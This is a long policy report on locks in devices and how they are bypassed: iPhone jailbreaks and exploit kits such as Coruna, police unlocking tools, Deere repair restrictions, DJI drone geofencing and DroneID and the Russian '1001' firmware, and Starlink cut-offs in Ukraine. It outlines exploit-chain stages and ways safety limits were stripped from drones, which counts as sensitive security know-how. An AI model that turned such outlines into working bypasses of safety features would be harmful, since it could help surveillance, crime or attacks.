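Some older iPhones have a flaw that Apple can never repair. In June 2026 researchers at Paradigm Shift published usbliter8, an attack on the boot ROM of the A12 and A13 chips, as The Hacker News (2026) reported. The attacker needs physical possession of the phone and a small circuit board connected by cable. Gizchina's *Apple's Newest Unpatchable Exploit Hits iPhone XR to iPhone 11* (2026) notes that newer chips are immune and compares usbliter8 with checkm8, a boot ROM flaw from 2019. The two flaws cover every iPhone generation from the 4S of 2011 to the 11 of 2019. usbliter8 can permanently weaken Apple's control over the phone's software, but the owner's data can remain protected because the attack does not directly breach the Secure Enclave, the separate processor that guards passcodes and encryption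 keys.

### What owners wanted, and what professionals can still do

Early jailbreakers wanted to install apps that Apple kept out of its App Store, change how the phone looked, and use another phone network. Some also wanted pirated apps. Apart from the pirated apps, Apple later provided much of this itself. Jailbreakers had a panel of quick settings on the second version of the system, and Apple added its own, Control Center, in iOS 7. It added support for other keyboards in iOS 8, dark mode in iOS 13 and home-screen widgets in iOS 14. Since 2015 owners have been able to install apps they compile themselves without paying for a developer account, and EU rules have since made Apple allow rival app stores in Europe.

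Demand seems to have fallen accordingly. In 2013, people downloaded evasi0n, the jailbreak for iOS 6, more than seven million times in its first four days. When the iOS 26 jailbreak came out, the reader with the top-rated comment at MacRumors asked whether people were still jailbreaking. Bada (2026), in *La renaissance du jailbreak*, raised much the same question, given that EU rules had already partly opened up the iPhone.

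Loss of interest can't be the whole explanation, because security teams still need jailbroken phones to see what an app does while it is running. Cellebrite, an Israeli company best known for selling phone-unlocking tools to police, advised these teams that new iPhones cannot be reliably jailbroken. The teams needed jailbreaks as much as before, so iPhones must have become harder to jailbreak.

A skilled team can still jailbreak a new iPhone. In October 2026, researchers from the security company Calif demonstrated an iPhone 18 Pro jailbreak that survived a restart at a conference in Paris. A week later they jailbroke the new iPhone Duo on the day it went on sale. iTnews' *Apple rains on MIE-bypassing iPhone jailbreak parade with iOS update* (2026) reports that they got past Memory Integrity Enforcement, a hardware protection against spyware that Apple had introduced a year earlier. Three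 days after the second demonstration, Apple released iOS 27.2, which fixed most of the flaws.

Calif used AI in the work but has not said how, according to the Russian news report *iPhone Duo взломали в день старта продаж* (2026). It does not plan to release a tool for ordinary users, so in late 2026 owners of current iPhones had no public jailbreak, although a private company had broken the newest model within hours. A hobbyist who finds a good iPhone flaw today can report it to Apple or sell it, so publishing it as a free jailbreak means giving up a lot of money.

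### The US ban on breaking digital locks

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law of 1998, bans getting past a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as a phone's operating system. It also bans supplying tools or services for doing so. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions, but only from the first ban.

The 2010 phone exemption allowed owners to jailbreak their phones but could not allow anyone else to offer them a jailbreaking tool or service, as Seltzer points out in *Infrastructures of Censorship and Lessons from Copyright Resistance*. Very few owners can write such a tool themselves, so the exemption as written was of little use to most of them. The same limit applied when the Librarian extended the exemption to tablets in 2015.

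In practice the gap mattered less, because Apple has generally not threatened jailbreakers with legal action. It has fixed the flaws they used, often credited them in the release notes, and hired at least two of them. Apple did not sue George Hotz over his years of work on iPhones, but Sony later sued him under the same law over the PlayStation 3. Seltzer argues that the ban mostly constrains businesses, which are large enough to be worth suing, and does little to stop pirates.

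### Tractors and the right to repair

Farmers had a stronger grievance than iPhone owners who wanted a different keyboard. Some repairs to a modern tractor require software to clear a fault code or pair a new part with the machine, and John Deere reserved its full repair software for authorised dealers. In 2015 the Librarian of Congress allowed owners to bypass a tractor's locks to repair it, but they still had to find software that could do the job.

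Antitrust law provided another way to challenge repair locks. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a competition regulator, sued Deere in January 2025, days before a change of president. Five states took part in the case, which accused the company of illegally forcing farmers to use its dealers. Andrew Ferguson, then a Republican member of the commission, dissented from the decision to sue. By the time Deere settled, on 8 July 2026, he was chairman, and Ferguson (2026) presented the agreement as a real benefit to farmers. Deere's repair lock therefore had opponents in both parties, which made it politically weak even if it was well engineered.

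A July settlement with the FTC and five states requires Deere to give farmers and independent repairers the same repair resources as its dealers for ten years. Insurance Journal's *Deere Settles Lawsuit by FTC, States Over Equipment Repair Restrictions* (2026) reports that the settlement covers new resources once more than half of the dealers can use them, and that the payment is $1 million. Deere had already agreed in April to pay farmers $99 million in a separate case, according to Equipment World's *Deere Settles With FTC, 5 States to End Right-to-Repair Lawsuit*. 404 Media's *Farmers Finally Get a John Deere Right to Repair Agreement* judged that the July settlement was enforceable and that earlier ones had largely preserved the status quo.

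The settlement achieved this result without anyone having to break Deere's lock. In effect, it is a large authorised exemption that Deere did not want to grant. It may also extend beyond repair. AgWeb's *FTC Orders John Deere Provide Repair Software and Diagnostic Tools to Farmers* lists, among the things farmers can now do, bypassing shutdowns triggered by the tractor's emissions system. Those shutdowns serve a public purpose, unlike a rule about who may clear a fault code. If a robot maker uses the same lock to protect its safety limits and its repair monopoly, a campaign against the monopoly could loosen the safety limits too.

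### The San Bernardino iPhone

In December 2015 two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered an iPhone 5c that one of them, Syed Farook, used for his county job. The phone had a four-digit passcode and could erase its data after ten wrong guesses. Four digits allow only 10,000 combinations, so the limit on guesses provided nearly all of the protection.

In February 2016 a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to help the FBI remove that limit. Apple was to supply software that would stop the phone from erasing its data and let the FBI enter passcode guesses electronically, without added delays. The FBI needed Apple's help because the phone would run only software that Apple had signed.

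Apple refused. Its chief executive, Tim Cook, argued that the precedent would let the government force any technology company to undermine the security of its products. The Justice Department replied that Apple could keep the software on its own premises and destroy it afterwards. This addressed the risk that the software would leak, but not Cook's concern that the government could use the precedent to obtain similar orders.

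No court settled the question. The day before the hearing in March, the government said that a third party had shown it a possible way into the phone. A week later it announced that the FBI had unlocked the phone, and it dropped the case. Five years later, the *Washington Post* identified the third party as Azimuth Security, a small Australian company. According to 9to5Mac's summary of that story, Azimuth's founder, Mark Dowd, had found one flaw, and his colleague David Wang combined it with two others to gain control of the phone's main processor. Wang then wrote software that tried every passcode. The FBI paid $900,000, though Techdirt's *Small Australian Company Cracked The San Bernardino Shooter's IPhone For The FBI* (2021) gives a range of $900,000 to $1.3 million. It also reports that the phone held no useful evidence.

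James Comey, then the FBI's director, said that the tool worked only on the 5c and on older iPhones without a fingerprint sensor. Even on those, it was not useful for long. The first flaw was in code that Apple shared with other companies, and a routine update reportedly fixed it a month or two later, according to Slashdot's *How the FBI Managed To Get Into the San Bernardino Shooter's iPhone* (2021).

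Security updates protect a phone while its owner has it and installs them, but a seized phone normally stays on the software version it had when the police took it. The police can keep the phone until somebody finds a flaw in that version. Updates therefore offer little protection against an attacker who has the device and can wait, and an army that had captured a robot would be in the same position.

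### What police can buy

The FBI paid the whole cost of a bypass for one phone, while companies that sell unlocking tools spread the cost over many customers. Grayshift, founded in 2016, sells one called GrayKey. By 2020, at least 2,000 US law enforcement agencies had bought such tools, mostly from Grayshift and Cellebrite.

The vendors do not publish full lists of the phones they can open, so the best public evidence comes from leaked documents. A Cellebrite list from April 2024 showed no working method for locked iPhones on iOS 17.4, then the current release, or later. Documents about GrayKey from late 2024 showed only partial access to recent iPhones on iOS 18.0. These lists are now old, but they suggest a race between Apple and the vendors, with Apple's newest version ahead when the documents leaked. They also suggest that police cannot open every phone and that a phone which is safe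 today may not stay safe in storage.

The prices offered for iPhone flaws are another measure of the phone's security, and they do not depend on whether hobbyists are interested. Brokers buy flaws and resell them, mostly to governments. In 2019, the broker Zerodium advertised up to $2 million for a way to take over an iPhone remotely without any action by its owner. By 2024, its competitor Crowdfense was advertising $5 million to $7 million for iPhone attacks. These figures are only offers, and brokers have reason to advertise large sums. But the rise suggests that Apple's work has made iPhones much more expensive to break into.

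A determined government can still break into an iPhone. In September 2026 Apple fixed a flaw that it said someone may have used in an "extremely sophisticated attack" on particular people. iTnews reports that the warning covered every version before iOS 27, and that owners of the oldest supported iPhones had to wait another four weeks for the fix. Apple did not name the attacker. Most owners of those phones could not remove Apple's restrictions themselves, because there was no public jailbreak for the version they were running, but a better-funded attacker may have broken through.

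### Serbia

A company that sells unlocking tools also restricts access, by deciding which governments may buy them and setting terms for their use. Amnesty International's *Serbia* (2024) describes how those terms failed when Serbian police and intelligence officers used phone-unlocking products, along with spyware, against journalists and activists. The spyware, NoviSpy, was for Android phones, so the case is more about the trade in police tools than about the iPhone.

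While a person was in custody or at an interview, Serbian officers took the phone, often unlocked it with Cellebrite's tool, and installed NoviSpy before handing it back, according to bne IntelliNews' *Amnesty accuses Serbia of spying on journalists and activists* (2024). The spyware reached dozens of people. One target was the investigative journalist Slaviša Milanov. Amnesty International's *A Digital Prison* records that Norway had donated Cellebrite tools to the Serbian interior ministry.

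After investigating, Cellebrite announced in February 2025 that it had stopped the relevant customers in Serbia from using its products. A robot maker could impose a similar sanction, but Cellebrite's came only after outside researchers had found traces on the victims' phones, and it could not undo the surveillance. Amnesty International documented another case in which the authorities used a Cellebrite product to break into a youth activist's phone in much the same way.

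### How the Coruna kit spread

In Serbia the tools at least stayed with the government that had them. Coruna, a kit for breaking into iPhones, did not. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traces it through three sets of users in less than a year:

- In February 2025 Google captured parts of the kit when a customer of a surveillance company used it against selected targets.
- That summer a suspected Russian espionage group planted it on hacked Ukrainian websites, where it attacked chosen iPhone users in one area.
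- By the end of the year criminals operating from China had put it on a large number of fake finance websites, where it attacked vulnerable iPhones wherever their owners were.

The Coruna kit held 23 exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw), which formed five complete chains for iOS 13.0 to 17.2.1. Each chain needed several exploits because Apple had built several layers of protection. A typical chain began with a flaw in the browser, then defeated a check on where a program may jump in memory, escaped the compartment that confines web pages, and took over the kernel. Finally, it bypassed a layer that protects memory even from the kernel. In 2011 hobbyists had given away a jailbreak that worked when the owner visited a web page. Coruna also needed only a visit, but the criminals used it to steal cryptocurrency and search people's notes for bank details.

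SecurityWeek's *Nation-State iOS Exploit Kit ‘Coruna’ Found Powering Global Attacks* reports that the security company iVerify found the kit independently of Google. iVerify called the campaign the first known mass attack on iOS, according to Nextgov's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026).

The evidence on who built Coruna is good but not conclusive. Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026) quotes Rocky Cole of iVerify, who said that the kit had cost millions of dollars to develop and resembled tools that others had publicly attributed to the US government. It also quotes a TechCrunch report in which two former employees of the US military contractor L3Harris, speaking anonymously, said that its hacking division, Trenchant, had built at least part of Coruna. Google did not name a maker.

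According to daily.dev's *An iPhone-hacking toolkit used by Russian spies*, Peter Williams, a former general manager of Trenchant, received a seven-year prison sentence for selling eight hacking tools to a Russian broker for $1.3 million. The article links him to the kit's leak, but Pixel Envy's *TechCrunch* cautions that nobody has established how the kit got out. Google's researchers also call the route unclear, though they suspect an active market in second-hand exploits.

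Whether or not Coruna was among the tools Williams sold, he received an average of $162,500 for each, less than a fifth of what the FBI had paid Azimuth to open one old phone. A thief can charge less because he does not have to recover the cost of finding the flaws. The high price of breaking an iPhone therefore keeps out criminals only until a government loses control of a tool it bought. Makers of locked robots would face the same problem if a state developed a bypass for its own use, because the companies and officials who handled it could sell it to people who could never have found it themselves.

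Updates limited the damage from Coruna. In January 2024, a year before Google first saw the kit, Apple fixed the newest of the browser flaws that Coruna used. Coruna did not work on the latest version of iOS, so the criminals were relying on people who had not updated. Eight days after Google's report, Apple released a fix for old phones that could not move beyond iOS 15. The fix also temporarily disabled the Dopamine jailbreak on those phones, because that hobbyist tool depended on some of the same flaws.

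## DJI drones: no-fly zones and modified firmware in wartime

DJI, a company in Shenzhen, China, makes most of the small camera drones flown for fun or work. *Drone Security and the Mysterious Case of DJI's DroneID* (Schiller, Chlosta and colleagues, 2023) puts its share of the consumer market at 94 per cent. DJI built two safeguards against misuse into its drones. One kept them out of places such as airports and prisons. The other made each drone broadcast its own position and its pilot's, so that the authorities could find the pilot. Hobbyists, and later both sides in the war in Ukraine, found ways past these safeguards. DJI has since voluntarily dropped the no-fly zones in Europe and the United States.

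### How the no-fly zones worked

Geofencing uses satellite positioning to keep a machine inside or outside an area on a map. DJI introduced its version in 2013, when few rules for consumer drones existed. Leswing explained in *Why Your Drone Can’t Fly Near Airports Anymore* (2015) that the drone compared its GPS position with a map of restricted areas, warned the pilot and would not enter them. The map was stored on the drone. Schiller and colleagues found that the flight controller, the computer that keeps the drone stable in the air, checked this map when approving a flight.

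A DJI drone would not take off inside a restricted zone. Hunterbrook's *China’s DJI, World’s Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports* describes how a drone already in the air would slow down and hover at the edge of a zone. If it got inside, it landed by itself, and the pilot could steer it sideways but not make it climb. In 2015, after a DJI drone crashed on the White House grounds, the company used this system to stop flights in the Washington area.

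The geofence was therefore an on-device lock that could enforce only the restrictions in its stored map. In late 2015 DJI added temporary restrictions, such as those over forest fires, but a drone had to go online to receive them, so an owner who had not connected since a fire broke out could still fly over it.

DJI also granted exemptions. In less sensitive zones, owners could unlock the drone themselves after registering a phone number and a credit card. This gave DJI their contact details but did not require proof that the flight was safe or legal. Professionals who wanted to fly in more sensitive places applied to DJI, which said it had staff on duty around the clock and answered most requests within 30 minutes. Police, fire and rescue services could get a certificate that lifted the limits for at least five years, according to *QEP* (Singh, 2021), a guide to the scheme on DJI's website.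 The agency sent DJI a list of its drones' serial numbers and accounts, and the certificate worked only in the country where the agency had applied.

DJI did not expect its geofencing system to stop everyone. In 2017 its head of European public policy called its safety systems "advisory" and said DJI had designed them for the average responsible person. In 2022 a spokesman, Adam Lisberg, said geofencing was for "notification, not enforcement" and did not bother determined hackers, DroneDJ reported. Geofencing did more than notify users, since it also prevented take-off, but Lisberg fairly described which users it could stop.

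### The identification signal

The second safeguard, DroneID, is a radio signal that DJI drones send out in flight. It contains the drone's serial number and the locations of the drone, its takeoff point and its pilot. DJI sold a receiver for the signal called AeroScope. Airports, government agencies and private businesses used AeroScope to watch the airspace around their sites, according to DroneDJ's *DJI halts production of its AeroScope drone detection product* (2023).

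The signal was not encrypted, although DJI had said that it was and that only authorised AeroScope users could read it. The security researcher Kevin Finisterre proved this in March 2022, DroneXL (2022) reported, and Schiller and colleagues built their own receiver from ordinary radio equipment. The drones they tested repeated the signal every 0.64 seconds, and one message was enough to locate both the drone and the pilot. Their prototype decoded about 37 per cent of the messages, which gave a new position roughly every two seconds, but it worked only within about 10 metres.

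The researchers could also make a drone report a false position for its pilot, because nothing checked whether the coordinates were plausible. DroneID was therefore good at finding pilots who did not know about it or did not mind being located, but much less reliable for finding anyone trying to hide.

Schiller and colleagues also found 16 security flaws in DJI's devices, all of which DJI later fixed. Some gave an attacker enough control to switch off the geofence or other limits. One let an attacker change a radio chip's software after the drone had checked the software's signature, so a valid signature no longer guaranteed that the running code was DJI's.

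### The market in unlocked drones

By 2017, pilots could pay to bypass the geofence on DJI drones. VICE's *Drone Pilots Are Buying Russian Software* describes Coptersafe, a small online business in Russia that sold add-on circuits and downloadable software, for which some pilots paid hundreds of dollars. Some products let drones fly in no-fly zones, and others raised the limits on height and speed.

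Coptersafe's spokesman said the idea came from his own aerial video company, which DJI's geofences had stopped from filming in places where local authorities had given it permission. Other customers thought they should control a product they had paid for. Official exemptions did not fully satisfy either group because they did not cover the most sensitive places, such as the airspace directly over a runway. Pilots could escape the geofence by turning off GPS, but they then lost useful functions, including the drone's automatic return.

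Finisterre confirmed that the products worked but said much simpler methods existed. He said most pilots wanted a tool they could click on or pay for. Coptersafe's prices therefore show how much buyers would pay for convenience, but they are weak evidence of how hard the lock was to break.

DJI responded with a software update in July 2017. Its technology security director warned that modified drones could fly unstably and condemned changes made for unsafe or illegal use, according to SiliconANGLE's *DJI updates drone software to prevent flight restriction hacking* (2017). Such an update protects only drones whose owners install it, and the people most interested in unlocking their drones had good reason to avoid installing it.

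### Ukraine asks DJI to ground Russian drones

Both armies used DJI drones after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. They mostly wanted quadcopters such as the folding Mavic, a series DJI launched in 2016 (Hambling, *Moving Targets*, 2025). A soldier could use one to watch enemy positions, direct artillery or drop grenades.

In March 2022 Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's minister of digital transformation, asked DJI to block every drone bought and activated in Russia, Syria or Lebanon. DroneDJ's *What DJI said in response to Ukraine’s request to block Russians* (2022) prints the letter and the reply. DJI offered to geofence all of Ukraine if the government formally asked, but warned that this would affect every DJI drone there, including Ukraine's own. The geofence would also miss any drone whose owner did not go online to download the new map.

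DJI had placed a no-fly zone over most of Iraq and Syria in 2017 to stop fighters there from turning its drones into weapons, according to TweakTown's *Ukraine wants DJI to ground its drones used by Russia*. But a geofence restricts drones by location, so it could not separate the two armies in Ukraine, which were flying the same models over the same ground. In Tom's Guide's *Ukraine asks DJI to make country 'no-fly' zone for Russian-operated drones*, Lisberg said the company could not sort drones by where their owners had registered them. By DJI's account, then, it could not cut off individual drones the way a satellite operator can cut off individual terminals.

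Ukrainians were already suspicious of DJI, which had been accused of deliberately weakening their AeroScope receivers and had denied it. The organiser of a Facebook group with more than 15,000 members advised drone pilots to stop updating DJI's apps. Renewability depends on trust in the maker, because it can't repair a lock, or improve anything else, on machines whose owners are afraid to install its updates.

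### How Ukrainian pilots hid from AeroScope

The identification signal was a more urgent problem for Ukraine than the geofence. The Ukrainian government believed that Russian forces were using AeroScope to find and kill drone pilots. According to C4ISRNET's *How Ukraine learned to cloak its drones from Russian surveillance* (2022), a Ukrainian air-intelligence unit said that Russia could locate the unit's pilots and start targeting them within five or six minutes. DJI had told Fedorov that the signal "cannot be turned off". This was false, as drone researchers had quietly shown in 2018.

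In early May 2022 programmers released free, open-source software that switched the signal off using a setting in the drone's own firmware. Ukrainian units adopted it, and some used other programs with the same effect. Within weeks, according to a drone researcher and a Ukrainian officer, DJI was shipping drones on which the setting no longer worked. Some older drones on which pilots had already switched the signal off were at risk of becoming detectable again. In October one Ukrainian unit said that Russians with AeroScope still saw its pilots "a lot".

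Schiller and colleagues tested a hidden command that also seemed to disable parts of the signal. The drone kept broadcasting, but the command replaced the information in the signal with the word "fake". DJI told them that outsiders should never have had access to the command, and blocked it in its latest model.

DJI was repairing a safety feature, as a maker is supposed to do when someone bypasses one, but the repair also restored a signal that could guide a rocket to a Ukrainian pilot's position. The security writer known as the grugq (2022), in *A cool story, buried beneath bollocks*, objected to C4ISRNET's portrayal of AeroScope as a surveillance tool. He pointed out that DJI had built it to satisfy Western governments worried about drones near airliners. He added that the United States had wanted commercial drones to be unsafe to use in battle ever since the Islamic State flew them against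 US-backed forces. He is right about where AeroScope came from, but he offers no evidence that its makers intended to expose pilots to artillery. Pilots were exposed whatever the intent, because anybody with a suitable receiver could read the signal.

DJI stopped making AeroScope in March 2023. According to The Siasat Daily (2023), DJI's former head of policy, Brendan Schulman, suggested two reasons: the company had little incentive to maintain a feature that helped US security agencies while they were attacking it, and US rules were about to require an identification signal anyway.

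### The sales halt and the routes around it

On 26 April 2022, DJI announced that it was temporarily suspending all business in Russia and Ukraine while it reviewed its compliance with the law in various countries (DJI, 2022). A spokesperson said the company was making a statement about its principles, not about any country (Gordon, 2022, *Chinese drone maker DJI has suspended sales in both Ukraine and Russia*).

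DJI drones kept reaching the front after the halt. In *Russia's Quadcopter Express*, Stewart and Woods (2023) found in trade records that small Russian firms with no history of importing quadcopters had begun to buy them in huge quantities. One Moscow company bought from Hong Kong, and a single supplier in the United Arab Emirates shipped more than $2.9 million of DJI products to Russia. Other goods passed through countries such as Kazakhstan, which is in a customs union with Russia. Volunteer groups raised money for drones on the messaging app Telegram, and a state television presenter held a telethon to buy more than 100. In 2023 an office of the Russian presidency was still inviting bids to supply DJI parts.

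This was proxy access on a national scale, and most of it needed no deception. The drones were on general sale and usually not subject to export controls, so a shop in a third country broke no law by selling them. Stewart and Woods judged the supply nearly impossible to cut off. They also found signs that a DJI affiliate had supplied a Russian company for much of 2022, which would mean that part of DJI's own network was breaching the company's halt on sales.

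Ukraine also obtained its DJI drones through third parties, but Ukrainian manufacturers have since begun to make their own drones, which the army can use without having to remove a foreign maker's lock. In September 2026, Vyriy Industries presented the Slavic, a reconnaissance drone intended to replace Chinese quadcopters (Stanovych, 2026, *Mavic vs Slavic*).

### The 1001 firmware

Russia got drones through resellers, but they arrived with DJI's limits still in place. In July 2023 a volunteer group called Russian Hackers for the Front released modified firmware, named "1001", for the Mavic 3. Shakirov's *Hackers Disrupt Russia's Drone Weaponization Network* describes it as a jailbreak that turned off DroneID and removed the no-fly zones and the limits on height and distance. It also let pilots fly without GPS, which protected them against false satellite signals. The Record's *Cyberattack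 deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones* adds that it allowed larger batteries. Nobody could return a drone to its original state afterwards. The group kept extending the firmware to other models and newer versions of DJI's software, and had reached version 53 by mid-2025.

#### Restricting access to a jailbreak

The group did not publish the 1001 firmware. A soldier or volunteer had to take the drone to an approved service centre, which installed the firmware from a special laptop that the group supplied and controlled through a server. Shakirov thinks the group wanted to keep the firmware from civilians and from Ukraine. People who had broken DJI's access restriction thus immediately set up one of their own. It seems to have held fairly well, though Shakirov mentions occasional reports of leaked versions.

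The arrangement also made it cheap to modify drones in large numbers. Under the cost condition for a bypass, even a hypothetical development cost of $5 million would be only $20 a drone when spread across 250,000 drones. Staff at the service centres installed the bypass.

#### How many drones?

All the totals come from the Russian side. By August 2024 the group claimed to have modified more than 90,000 drones at over 400 service centres. It claimed 200,000 by March 2025 and 250,000 by the end of May. These figures imply an average of about 250 drones a day in the first year and 500 to 560 a day after that.

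Samuel Bendett, an analyst at the Center for Naval Analyses, a US research organisation, questioned the first of these totals, and DroneXL noted that nobody could verify it independently. Shakirov found the numbers plausible, since 500 drones a day is only one or two for each service centre. His calculation shows that the network could have modified that many drones, but not that it did. The totals are also cumulative, and drones at the front do not last long, so the number of modified drones in use at once must have been far below 250,000.

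Russian military bloggers later gave a higher estimate of more than 400,000 modified Mavics since August 2023, in a post that Bendett relayed. Robotics Press' *400,000 Modified DJI Mavics in Ukraine Redefine the Western Procurement Risk Calculus* treats this as an order-of-magnitude estimate, and the figure may include drones with other firmware. But even a tenth of that number would be 40,000 jailbroken drones. DJI's locks had practically no effect on how many drones the Russian army could use.

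#### The attack on the servers

In July 2025 unknown attackers got into the servers that supplied the service centres, displayed a false message on the laptops and then shut the servers down. The group behind the firmware told hundreds of centres to disconnect their laptops, which stopped new installations. It said it had checked the firmware and found no changes.

Nobody claimed the attack. Shakirov thought Ukrainian military intelligence was a reasonable guess because it had claimed a February 2024 attack on COS Project, another Russian effort to modify drone equipment. That earlier attack prevented users from updating their controllers. The Kyiv Post, describing what appears to be the same attack, relayed a much stronger claim, that Russian forces had lost access to their drones.

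Controlled distribution gave the Russian group a weakness that Ukraine's open-source program did not have. Once people have copied a free program, there is no central server for an enemy to shut down. The Russian group mostly kept its firmware from the enemy, but a single break-in could halt the whole network. Shakirov estimated that Russia would have 500 to 560 fewer modified drones for each day of interruption. Drones that already had the firmware kept it, and if the later total of 400,000 is even roughly right, installations soon resumed.

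### Why DJI dropped its no-fly zones

DJI was preparing to remove the geofence from other users' drones while armies were removing it from their own. The change began in January 2024 in the UK and several EU countries, including Belgium, Germany and France. It reached Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg that June, according to heise online's *DJI no longer wants to prevent drone flights in no-fly zones*, and the United States on 13 January 2025. The drones now warn pilots who approach a restricted area but let them decide whether to enter. In the United States, DJI also replaced its own map with official data from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which removed the mismatch that Coptersafe's spokesman had complained about.

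DJI (2025) argued that its geofence had filled a gap in regulation that no longer existed. In 2013 drones were new and rules were few. Aviation authorities have since drawn up their own zones, and operators are legally responsible for obeying them. Since early 2024 the FAA has also enforced Remote ID, which requires most drones to broadcast their identity and position by an open standard. DJI compared Remote ID to a licence plate and said that it gave the authorities the tools to enforce existing rules.

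DJI had also needed staff day and night to process the exemptions. The company said saving money was not a main reason for the change, according to DroneXL (2025).

Some observers suspected that DJI had dropped the geofence in retaliation for the US government's threat to ban its products. AOPA's *DJI replaces geofences with advisories* reports that DJI denied this. The timing supports the denial, since DJI had made the same change in Europe a year earlier. The geofence was voluntary, so DJI could remove it whenever it liked. In 2015 Senator Chuck Schumer had proposed requiring geofencing on every drone sold in America, but the bill stalled, and the FAA told Hunterbrook that it did not require it.

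### The Los Angeles collision

On 9 January 2025, four days before the US change, a small DJI drone hit and damaged the wing of a Canadian firefighting aircraft over the Palisades fire in Los Angeles. Critics quickly connected the two events. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* quotes Schulman, who no longer worked for DJI, as writing that there was "substantial evidence over the years" that automatic geofencing had contributed significantly to aviation safety. He worried most about pilots who did not know the rules.

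The collision is weak evidence for keeping the geofence, which was still in force at the time and did not prevent the flight. The FAA had temporarily restricted flights over the fire, but a drone that had not gone online since then would not have had the restriction on its map. Schulman's argument about uninformed pilots is stronger, because they were the people the geofence could stop, and a warning will stop fewer of them than a block on takeoff.

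The case also exposed a gap in DJI's alternative. PetaPixel's *Man Who Crashed Drone into Firefighting Airplane Gets Jailtime* (2025) identifies the drone as a Mini 3 Pro. It weighed less than 250 grams, so the Remote ID rules did not apply to it. The Day After AI's *DJI Ends Geofencing* quotes the FBI as saying it had to "work backwards through investigative means" to find the operator.

Investigators still found the drone's operator, Peter Akemann, who agreed before the end of January to plead guilty to unsafe operation of an unmanned aircraft, according to the Justice Department's *Culver City Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Recklessly Crashing Drone*. Courthouse News' *LA County man gets two weeks over drone crash* (2025) reports that a judge later sentenced him to two weeks in prison, fined him $9,500 and ordered him to pay $147,000 in restitution, citing the need for deterrence.

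### Preventing misuse or tracing it

DJI's change replaced a system that prevented some misuse with one that helps trace it. Prevention works before any harm occurs and does not depend on knowing who the pilot is. But it blocks legitimate flights, such as those by fire crews, so the maker has to run a system of exemptions. Tracing leaves legitimate pilots alone and raises the risk of punishment for those who misuse drones. That risk is considerable for a hobbyist like Akemann, who had money and a reputation to lose.

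Tracing does little against someone who is willing to be caught or whom no court can reach. Fines did not deter the Russian army, and the 1001 firmware removed the identification signal along with the no-fly zones. Both safeguards depended on software in the drone, so they failed together against the best-organised attackers. Tracing also endangers honest users if the wrong people can read the signal, as Ukrainian pilots discovered. It always comes too late to protect the first victim. The firefighting aircraft survived its collision, but if a drone brought down an airliner, a penalty afterwards would be a poor substitute for prevention.

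Governments, including Russia's, are nevertheless moving towards tracing drones. Since March 2026 Russia has required civilian drones to carry identification hardware. From 1 October it also rejects flight plans for drones above 250 grams that are not connected to a state tracking system, according to TechRadar's *Russia cracking down on drone usage* (2026). After seven months the system had 1,205 registered drones, although Russian factories produced 16,398 civilian drones in 2024 alone. Officials have said they will be able to land all the drones in an area at the press of a button, but the published rules describe only a feed of data from the drone, with no channel for sending it orders.

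## Starlink terminals in the war in Ukraine

A Starlink terminal is a small dish that connects its user to the internet through low-orbit satellites run by SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. The dish is useless without access to that network, whereas a DJI drone still flies when its owner keeps it away from DJI's servers, so modified firmware was enough to remove the drone's restrictions. After Russian units lost their Starlink connections in February 2026, one pro-war channel posted a video of soldiers using a terminal as a lunch table, according to The Insider's *No connection* (2026).

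Both armies had come to depend on Starlink. *Tethered to Starlink* (Kuragina, 2026) reports that Ukraine received its first terminals four days after the full-scale invasion began in February 2022, and had about 200,000 by the autumn of 2025. Units use them to share live video from reconnaissance drones, direct artillery and keep command posts in touch. One artilleryman said that a live feed let his unit start observing a target and open fire within three to five minutes.

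### How Russian units got online

SpaceX did not sell Starlink in Russia, but Russian units were using it by 2024. Importers brought terminals in through other countries, and intermediaries there activated the accounts. Russian government databases listed some of the smuggled terminals as meeting technical regulations. The Insider reports that troops tried to place terminals as close to the front as possible and mounted some on horses as mobile access points. The network served these terminals because the accounts were in other people's names, so this was already proxy access.

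SpaceX could easily block service in Russia, because it had no legitimate customers there. According to Mint's *How Starlink limits force Ukraine to fight with the brakes on*, neither Starlink nor its military version works over Russian territory. But the Russian army was using Starlink terminals inside Ukraine, where small groups from both sides often held intermingled positions. As with DJI's no-fly zones, a block based on location could not cut off one army without also cutting off the other.

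The terminals' accounts were also of little help in identifying which army was using them. Only about half of Ukraine's terminals had come through official channels, so a terminal with an irregular history could have belonged to either side.

### The speed limit and the register

Russian drones made the problem urgent. In late 2025 Russian developers began fitting terminals to the Molniya, a cheap drone made partly of plywood and foam, and by January its pilots could hit vehicles up to 100 kilometres behind the front. In mid-January they added Starlink to the faster BM-35, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026). Pilots could steer these drones in real time, and Ukraine found the link hard to jam. On 27 January a drone attack on a passenger train in the Kharkiv region killed at least five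 people. Ukraine and SpaceX then acted within about a week:

1. By 31 January a speed limit was in force. A terminal in Ukraine rebooted if it travelled faster than 90 km/h for two minutes, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine launches even more Starlink drones despite a 100mph limit* (2026). This disabled terminals on fast drones such as the BM-35, which flies at 150 to 200 km/h, but not those in trenches.
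2. On 2 February Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced a register of approved terminals, or "whitelist". Soldiers registered through DELTA, the army's battlefield management system. Civilians could apply at public service centres from 2 February and companies online from 3 February, according to the Donetsk Oblast Administration.
3. SpaceX cut off the terminals that were not on the register.

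The Institute for the Study of War dates the cut-off to 1 February, while *Russians cut off from the Starlink system*, by the Polish research institute OSW, dates it to 5 February. They may be referring to different steps. The earlier date fits the speed limit, and the later one fits the register, whose first batch covered terminals submitted by the end of 3 February, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *How to complete Starlink verification* (2026).

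The register worked because Ukraine had to identify only its own terminals, not Russian ones. Every unregistered terminal lost service. The burden fell on Ukrainian users, who queued from early morning at service centres that were short of electricity. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to the defence minister, said the vast majority managed to register and that the change caused Ukrainian forces no serious problems.

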